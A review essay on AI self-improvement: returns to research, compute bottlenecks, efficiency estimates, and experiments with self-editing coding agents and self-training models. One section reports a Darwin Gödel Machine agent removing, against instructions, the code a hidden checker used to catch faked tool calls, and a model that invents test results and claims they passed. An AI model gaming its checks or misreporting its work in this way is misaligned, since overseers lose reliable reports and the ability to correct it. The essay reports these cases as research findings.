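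The choice of benchmark affects the estimated returns more than the spending figures do. Spending in El Louadi's series rose 4.8-fold over five years, or about 2.3 doublings. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year in that time, it doubled nearly eight times, which would put r at about 3.5. The spending figures are too poor for this to be a serious estimate, but changing only the measure of output turns El Louadi's evidence of weak returns into evidence of strong ones.

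Rising research effort alone is also not evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, because each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last at any value of r.

A better test could still use MMLU. Researchers could pick a score that models passed several years ago, such as 70 per cent, and track how much training compute developers have needed to reach it since. That figure can keep falling long after the best models have no room left to improve their scores. Because a method can save more compute on one task or at one scale than another, researchers would have to repeat this with several tests and model sizes.

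They would also need a measure of research effort over the same years, adjusted for price changes. Erdil and colleagues calculate that estimating λ and β takes at least four measurements of output, and more if there is random variation. It would help if research effort had sometimes jumped or stalled, because it is hard to infer cause and effect from two smooth curves. Finally, they should check that their measure of effort predicts progress better than a model without it, which it did not do in the American productivity data.

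### Whether AI effort would bring the same returns

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only what human researchers achieved in the past. To apply it to AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that past discoveries affect the productivity of human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute in the same way. This may not be true, because if AI helps mostly with easily checked work, as they expect, it could run out of easy improvements sooner than a human team making the same number of discoveries across the whole field.

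The number of researchers also stands in for other inputs, since a field that doubled its staff usually acquired more computers, data and software as well. If those caused much of the progress, doubling only the number of AI systems doing research would achieve less than the historical figures suggest. The figures could also understate the effect, because a fast-growing human field takes on many beginners, which a growing population of AI copies does not.

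Another problem is that most of the data can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β. The ratio is enough to judge whether growth would eventually accelerate, but AI could increase research effort very suddenly, and the immediate speed-up would then depend on λ. Suppose r is 1.4 and research effort rises a hundredfold overnight. Progress immediately becomes 100 times faster if λ is 1, but only four times faster if λ is 0.3, and both values are compatible with the same history of steady growth. In chess, where Erdil and colleagues could estimate λ separately, it was about 0.39. At that value, a hundredfold increase in testing would make progress about six times faster, if the pattern held that far beyond the data.

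Large and sudden changes in research effort may already have begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Changes of that size could help researchers estimate λ for AI effort directly, but they also violate the simple ratio's assumption of steady growth.

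## Whether limited computing power holds the loop back

Automated research could give a laboratory a hundred times as many researchers within months, but they would have to share its existing chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and then grows to 1,000 researchers with no new chips. If nobody can do anything useful without an experiment, 900 researchers sit idle and progress is no faster. Economists would call researchers and chips perfect complements in this case. If the newcomers can replace some experiments with thought, for example by working out in advance which ones would fail, labour partly substitutes for chips and progress speeds up.

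The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a case falls between these extremes. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and laboratories respond by using 2 per cent more computing per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

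Economists often assume that σ stays constant, which gives

research effort = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers, and α is the weight of compute at the start. If the two inputs begin with equal weight and compute stays fixed, extra researchers multiply research effort as follows:

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
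|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Apart from the first row, the results for ten times the researchers are fairly similar, so a laboratory that made this increase might struggle to tell whether it faced a ceiling of 6, a ceiling of 32 or no ceiling.

If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, and a software-only loop can keep accelerating only if discoveries by themselves make later discoveries easier. In that case even a fixed human staff would produce an explosion, which nobody has seen happen. If σ is above 1, the usual threshold for returns to research applies. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of those returns counts towards that threshold.

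### What companies bought when prices changed

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The data ran from 2014 to 2024 and gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee.

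Their baseline version measures raw computing and puts σ at 2.58. At that value, computing and researchers are strong substitutes: a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads companies to use about 28 per cent more computing per employee. The other version measures the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs, on the reasoning that experiments must grow with the models they inform. This version puts σ at −0.10. Economic theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

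The same history supports opposite answers, depending on which price is used. Companies shifted their spending from wages towards computing as a unit of computing became cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that they were substituting computing for labour. But training runs grew so fast that an experiment of frontier size became more expensive, and spending a larger share on something as its price rises suggests that the buyer can't do without it.

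Whitfill and Wu regard the question as open. The baseline has somewhat better data, but if it were the right model, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer. The two versions still gave contrasting results when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or looked only at DeepMind. However, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, which indicates complements rather than substitutes.

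The weakest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes a constant number of frontier experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. When that equation is rearranged, an estimate near zero means only that companies training at a given scale did not cut their headcount when wages rose relative to the price of computing, which is weak evidence about experiments.

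One-third also looks far too low. Final training runs took an estimated 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which leaves nine units for experiments for every unit in a final run, if experiments include all training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Using too low a ratio would distort σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. A large experiment budget doesn't prove that experiments are indispensable, since companies would also buy a lot of computing if it were a cheap substitute for staff.

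Deliberately changing the inputs would give better evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

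### Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

Without such data, sceptics have borrowed figures from other industries. An estimate for American manufacturing puts σ between labour and capital at about 0.7, which caps the speed-up at roughly sixfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect more from AI research:

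- The factory estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Automated research could change it by many thousands.
- They measure the effect of more workers but not of better ones. Eight AI researchers surveyed for a separate forecast gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best.
- Firms reorganise around whatever is abundant. This takes years in manufacturing, but fast-thinking AIs might do it in days.
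- Research needs experiments rather than chips as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

The last reply works only if experiments can stay at that level of capability while the frontier advances. Whitfill and Wu note that if a run a thousandth of frontier size predicted full-size results, a company could run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. But a constant advantage of this kind does not remove a bottleneck. To do that, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, from runs a thousandth of frontier size, then a ten-thousandth, and so on.

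Forethought argues that past AI progress is evidence against the need for near-frontier experiments. According to figures in Cunningham and colleagues, training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs the world's chips could support falls by a sixth to a third each year. Forethought reasons that progress should have slowed if it depended on such runs.

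People who train the largest models are more cautious about small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can also make good ideas look useless. Training a model to reason at length before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, yet it became very valuable in larger models. A laboratory limited to small runs would therefore adopt some bad ideas and reject some of its best ones.

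Forethought estimates that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is between about 0.83 and 1. It considers it implausible that extra labour alone could raise research effort less than tenfold at most, partly because AI researchers could name many uses for unlimited labour, such as optimising every piece of code and stopping unpromising runs early. In this range, compute matters little at first but a great deal later. With 100,000 times the labour, research effort rises 20-fold if σ is 0.83 and 316-fold if it is 1.

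These figures assume that compute and labour start with equal weight. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If compute is given that weight, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 drops from 32-fold to just under eightfold, which is lower than Forethought thinks plausible. Forethought's conclusion that bottlenecks arrive late therefore depends on the starting weights as well as on σ.

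### Gains that need a large training run

Forethought's argument from history also assumes that measured progress came from research, but much of it may have come from bigger training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for the individual discoveries behind that gain.

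Researchers started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so combining the results of separate tests can badly overstate the total. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total below a factor of 100.

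Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as they set a harder performance target. They extended both curves to the scale of 2023's models and arrived at this breakdown:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better division of compute between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
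| Everything else in their count | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes save more computation at larger scales, and they make up 88 per cent of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 scale, the same methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of only about 20. One discovery from 2017 could therefore produce larger measured gains every year just because developers kept building bigger models. If so, progress could have continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, and Forethought's inference from history is much weaker.

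The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the model chosen for comparison. A mixture-of-experts transformer uses only part of its network for each piece of text, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. If developers train larger and larger models of this kind, their efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise relative to an ordinary transformer.

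It is less certain how far the result extends to frontier models. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap significantly, because researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Ho and colleagues had looked for scale-dependent gains in historical data and found them negligible, but such data probably contain too few old designs trained at modern scale to show the difference. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence for scale dependence conclusive, while Epoch AI gives it considerable weight but doesn't want to rely on one paper. The experiments support a widening gap within the range they tested, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

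Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what scale dependence would do to self-improvement. In the usual model, capability *C* is algorithmic efficiency *A* multiplied by training compute *T*, so better algorithms always help. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose compute, *T*, is 10. Raising the quality of the algorithms, *A*, from 5 to 10 doubles capability, *C*, from 50 to 100, but raising *A* to 100 adds nothing more, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. Even if a large number of AI researchers discovered much better methods, capability would stay at 100 until new chips arrived. If *T* then doubled to 20, *C* would rise to 400.

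Losing compute can also erase the gain from a better method. If *T* falls from 10 to 5, *C* is 25 whether *A* is 5 or 10, so the improvement that had doubled capability now adds nothing. The method is still known and would help again if the compute were restored. Real gains would shrink less abruptly, but Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest that a developer forced back to very small training runs would lose most of the advantage of modern methods as well as the compute itself.

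Cunningham and colleagues themselves offer a good reply to this. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to do large runs. They had little reason to look for other methods, and could not have tested methods for computers they did not own. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have strong reason to search for methods that work well on it, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved in the year before it wrote without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. It still suspects that large gains at a fixed scale are hard to find, because otherwise somebody would have found them.

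### Three times a year or sixty

Estimates of annual efficiency gains now range from about twofold to sixtyfold. Epoch AI also lists a sixfold estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Improvement per year | Source | What it covers | Stated range |
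|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | None |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 1.5 to 64 |
| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 2 to 50 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | 2 to 50 |
| 16 to 60 times | MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 | 2 to 200 |

Over five years, a threefold annual improvement would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 243, a tenfold one by 100,000, and a sixtyfold one by nearly 800 million.

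The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The lower figures leave out most of the work done after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason, which became important only after 2023. MIRI's figure includes that work. It also measures how little compute developers need to reach a level someone else has already reached, which is easier than advancing the frontier because a newcomer can train on a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its parent model's performance using 3 per cent of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the parent model, which makes copying look like a huge improvement in algorithms.

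The methods for estimating efficiency gains are also fragile. One compares the training compute of models that reached the same capability at different dates. GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4 and came out a month later with similar performance, which naively implies a 240-million-fold efficiency improvement per year. The other fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho and colleagues' version assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make their estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high, and Anson Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

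Faster efficiency gains make a software-only loop more plausible, but limited compute offsets much of that effect. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's growth in staff and computing imply returns to research of about 1 if efficiency triples every year. If σ is 1 and labour accounts for a third of research spending, those returns fall to about 0.3 when the number of chips is fixed. They would rise to about 0.7 if efficiency grew tenfold a year, and would exceed 1 only if it grew more than thirtyfold. Part of any measured efficiency gain may also come from larger training runs, which would lower the returns further.

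Forethought and Ho have both estimated the probability of an extreme outcome, in which software gains equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute arrive within a year. Forethought, which argues that bottlenecks will probably arrive late, puts it at 10 to 40 per cent, while Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts it at about 15 per cent.

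## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Most of the evidence so far comes from research done by people. In newer experiments, AI agents make the improvements, on a scale small enough for researchers to remove one part of the loop and see what difference it makes. Most of these agents edit only their scaffold, not the weights of the model inside it.

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and can be run on its own code. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), an audit of self-improvement claims, the self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

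### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The best-known experiment replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a deliberately simple coding agent. It consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round of the process works like this:

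1. The system picks a parent from an archive of working agents, which at first holds only the original.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one new feature, written up like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to another 140.
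5. The system stores every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, and discards the rest.

The choice of parent is random but favours agents with high scores and few working children. An agent's weight in the draw is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After ten children, its weight falls to about 0.045, slightly less than that of an agent with no children that solves only a fifth of its tasks. The search therefore returns to weak agents once the strong ones have many children.

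### What self-editing added

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent had scored about 14 per cent on both, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. When many agents take a small test, the top scorer tends to owe part of its score to luck.

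The edits were ordinary software engineering. They let the agents view selected lines of a file and replace one passage without rewriting the rest. The agents also began to reject any solution that changed only the tests, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
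|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the original agent makes every edit comes closest to testing recursion. It still improved a lot, so most of the gain did not depend on better agents being better editors. But its progress soon slowed, and it finished 10 or 11 points behind the full system. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the full system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made the edits.

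However, the full system cost more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one SWE-bench run cost $22,000 and took about two weeks, while a run without self-editing cost about $10,000. That is roughly $730 for each percentage point gained with self-editing and $530 without it. The full system's extra 11 points cost another $12,000, or nearly $1,100 each.

Testing probably took most of the money. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so if 41 of the 80 new agents reached that test, their runs alone would have cost about $14,000. Better agents are also generally more expensive to run. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. That is reasonable if the method does keep improving, but they leave open what a longer run would achieve. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same budget.

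### Going back to an earlier version

The archive lets the search recover from a bad edit, because any stored agent can become a parent. In the version that kept only the latest agent, a bad edit made every later improvement harder, and the final score was barely above the starting one. The archive also keeps agents that score lower than their parents but lead to better agents later. The best SWE-bench agent had two such ancestors, which a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded.

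People can also use the same record to roll an agent back. It contains every change to the code, and the model's weights never change, so restoring an earlier agent requires only its old code and the same model. Deciding how far back to go is harder. If a harmful edit enters in the third generation and nobody notices until the tenth, returning to the second generation removes the fault but also every useful edit made since then, unless somebody reapplies them one by one.

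*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system of the same type, warns that a faulty edit can persist in an agent's descendants. It adds that if such agents could write to outside systems, their changes might be hard to trace or reverse. For example, restoring an agent's code from an archive does not restore a database that the agent has altered.

The Success-Story Algorithm, which Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s, automated rollbacks. At checkpoints, the program undid recent changes to itself that had not led to a higher long-term rate of reward. This protects earlier gains only if the reward measures the right thing.

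### An agent that gamed its measure

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result as ordinary text, without running the tool, and reported that all the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to fix this. The agent's code printed special markers whenever it used a tool. A hidden checker looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

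One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that printed the markers the checker looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 with legitimate changes, such as deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run.

A search that relied on the score alone would have selected the edit that cheated and built on it. Hiding the checking code from the agents reduced this kind of cheating but did not prevent it. Once the researchers had read the edit, they could easily undo it using the archive, but the $22,000 estimate does not include the time people spend reading edits.

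### Whether the edits work elsewhere

Transfer was strong in some cases and almost absent in others. Zhang and colleagues took the best agents from the search, replaced the model inside, and compared them with the starting agent using the same new model:

| Where the agent evolved | New model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
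| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

*Darwin Gödel Machine* concludes that its agents' improvements generalise across models. That seems right on SWE-bench, where the gain was even larger with the newer Claude model. On Polyglot, however, the gain shrank from 16.5 points with the original model to little more than 1 point with the others.

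The gains also transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20 per cent.

Even a gain that transfers between benchmarks may be less useful in practice. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of the software projects would reject roughly half of recent agents' SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests.

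### High scorers with disappointing descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks should be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the scores that guided the search with the best score that each agent's descendants later reached.

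An agent's own score correlated only weakly with how well its best descendant did. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. A correlation of 0.4 means that an agent's own score accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in how well its best descendant does.

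Part of this gap may come from how it was measured. The original agent usually has one of the lowest scores, but every other agent, including the best, descends from it. Early agents therefore have high-scoring descendants partly because they have so many descendants. Comparing agents with equal numbers of descendants would give a clearer answer.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the pooled test results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A has passed 12 of its 20 tests and its descendants 30 of 80, while agent B has passed 8 of 20 and its descendants 52 of 80. A's own score is higher, 60 per cent to 40, but the system is more likely to continue from B because B and its descendants have passed 60 of 100 tests, compared with 42 for A and its descendants. Wang and colleagues checked how well this measure correlated with the best descendant's score, leaving out the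 results most directly tied to that score. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

The system also hands out tests one at a time. An agent that fails its first few tasks gets few further tests, while the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch. With 800 tests for each system, the results were:

| | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
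|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks (start 40.0%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Processor time | Broke down partway | 1,231 hours | 517 hours |
| Polyglot (start 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor time | 572 hours | 2,385 hours | 347 hours |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the scores alone are weak evidence for the new method. The difference in time is much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine took 31 hours for each point it gained on SWE-bench and 34 for each point on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine took 93 and 351. But every system had the same number of tests, and much of the reduction in time comes from running edits and tests in parallel, so the shorter times don't show that each gain needed fewer experiments.

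A longer run on all 500 tasks in the human-checked version of SWE-bench started from a better agent and raised its score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 related tasks that the search had never used, the starting agent scored 34.8 per cent and the improved agent 40.1. The gain on these new tasks was about two-thirds of the gain on the original ones, which suggests that most of the improvement was not specific to the tasks used in the search.

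Changing the model made at least as much difference as changing the scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and it scored 40 per cent, twice what Zhang and colleagues had reported with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The change of model added 20 points without any self-editing, compared with 16.7 points from the whole Huxley-Gödel search.

Better models can also make earlier scaffold edits unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues concede this may happen on today's coding benchmarks, but they expect features such as external memory and parallel work to remain useful on harder tasks.

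### Learning from other agents' attempts

The Mendel Gödel Machine (August 2026) gives the editing agent more evidence than earlier systems, which showed it one failed attempt at one task. Liu and colleagues sometimes also show it the same agent's attempt at a different task, which helps distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. At other times they show it how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task. These attempts are already in the archive, so the comparisons require no extra tests.

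Each system had 200 tests and 24 edits, and both used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Mendel version raised the SWE-bench score from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, while the Huxley version reached 73.3 per cent. On Polyglot, both started at 50.8 per cent, and the Mendel version reached 93.2 per cent and the Huxley version 77.9 per cent.

The Polyglot result is large enough to take seriously, but small differences between these systems mean little. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons with other branches, the score fell to 74.6 per cent. That is two tasks below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes no comparisons of either kind. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeated runs.

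A gain on one benchmark can become a loss on another. Agents that had evolved on Polyglot had mixed results on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger projects. The starting agent scored 16.7 per cent there. The Huxley agent, which had beaten the starting agent by 27 points on Polyglot, scored only 13.3 per cent, while the Mendel agent scored 26.7 per cent. Gains transferred more reliably to other models. When run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 70 per cent (Huxley) and 75 per cent (Mendel), against 45 per cent for the starting agent.

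### Who improves the search

In all three Gödel machines, the agents can edit their own code but not the procedure that chooses parents, assigns tests and maintains the archive. Human researchers made the improvements to that procedure from Darwin to Huxley to Mendel. Zhang and colleagues kept the procedure fixed to save money, and estimate that letting the system evolve it too could take exponentially more computing for the same gains. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that does make the procedure for self-modification editable.

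The direct way to test whether an improver has improved is to give the old and new versions the same starting program and compare the results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes such a test of AIDE², a system that searches for better AI research agents. An agent that the system had discovered and one that people had engineered each served as the improver in three runs. The discovered agent's runs ended at an average of 0.780 and the human-engineered agent's at 0.782. AIDE²'s developers call the result inconclusive. It suggests that the system could match a human design, but not that the next round of improvement would be faster.

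Building a good agent from scratch was even harder for most models in mid-2026. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) asked coding agents to develop other agents for tasks in mathematics, science and programming. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and task beat the average of the human-built agents, and four of the five used Anthropic's Claude models. The organisers also caught some agents cheating.

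### Speeding up model training

Better coding scaffolds help AI research only indirectly. Some other agents try to reduce the cost of training itself, where a gain directly improves algorithmic efficiency.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best ones. Google reported that one of its discoveries, a better rule for scheduling jobs in data centres, recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent because that code took up only about a twentieth of the total.

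These gains were already at production scale, so they did not have to transfer to larger models. They also benefited AlphaEvolve itself, which runs on Gemini, but only slightly. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the training code for a small language model, in a project called autoresearch. The agent repeatedly changed the code, ran a short training session and kept the change if the result was better. It made about 700 trials and kept about 20 changes, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. Karpathy reported that the gains added up and carried over to a larger model. The changes did not improve the agent itself, because it ran on a commercial model that this code had not trained.

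Cunningham and colleagues give a halving time of nine months for matching GPT-2. At that rate, an 11 per cent cut equals about six weeks of progress. That is a lot for one automated search, but a second search might not find as much.

### Why the next gains may cost more

Cunningham and Shetty model this problem as "apple-picking", in which the easiest gains come first. A picker starts with the lowest branches, and each further apple takes more effort even though the picker is as good as before.

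As an invented example, suppose a training program has many possible improvements of equal size. The cheapest costs $10 to find, the next $20, the next $30 and so on. The first ten cost $550 in total, the second ten $1,550 and the third ten $2,550. An agent that works at half the price would find the third ten for $1,275, less than its predecessor spent on the second ten. But if the agent gets no more efficient after that, the fourth ten will cost $1,775. The cost of each improvement stays constant only if the agents become more efficient as fast as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

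A new kind of agent can set off a short period of rapid improvement. People may have left many small improvements unmade because none was worth an afternoon of an engineer's time, and an agent that is cheap to run can make them all within days.

The Huxley-Gödel results loosely fit this pattern. The search that started at 40 per cent gained 16.7 points with 800 tests, or about 48 tests per point. The search that started at 53.2 per cent gained 8.2 points with 8,000 tests, or nearly 1,000 per point. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the longer search used a much larger set of tasks and needed more tests to tell its agents apart.

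The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as quickly as possible, allows a better test. The target stays fixed and each record builds on the code of earlier ones, so a gain counts only if it adds to those already made. In April 2026, METR published an analysis that separates contributions by people from those by agents. To estimate cost per gain, researchers would also need to know what each contributor spent, including on failed attempts.

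Autoresearch would be even easier to check. Somebody could restart the same agent from the improved code, give it another 700 trials, and count how many changes it keeps and how much time they save. Repeating this with a newer model would show how much a better agent can make up for any drop in gains.

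## Experiments with models that train on their own output

An agent that edits its scaffold leaves the model inside it unchanged. Other experiments change the weights, by training a model on text that it produced itself. Most of them repeat the same cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a set.
2. A checker scores the answers. It can be a program, another model, or the same model with a different prompt.
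3. The training program discards answers with low scores and trains the model on the rest.
4. The updated model goes back to the first step.

Training on randomly chosen answers would only teach the model to do what it already does. Any improvement has to come from the checker.

### Checking has to be easier than answering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the possible gain the generation–verification gap:

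gap = accuracy of the selected answers − accuracy of all answers

Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of its answers right, and a checker accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64 per cent of the accepted answers are right. The gap between this and the model's original accuracy is 24 points. If the updated model reproduces the accepted answers faithfully, its accuracy rises by roughly that amount. A checker that accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones would leave accuracy at 40 per cent.

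Song and colleagues measured the gap by having open models with up to 72 billion parameters (learned weights) check their own answers. On trivia questions, they found almost no gap. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent correctly, and using its own checks to select answers raised this by less than one percentage point, probably because a model that lacks a fact can't recognise it either.

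Sudoku should be ideal for selection, since checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. On four-by-four puzzles, selection raised the accuracy of the same model's answers from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent. But Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, because they were unable to check the grids.

A model can also check its work without judging it, by answering the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the most common answer was correct more often than a single answer on three sets of test problems.

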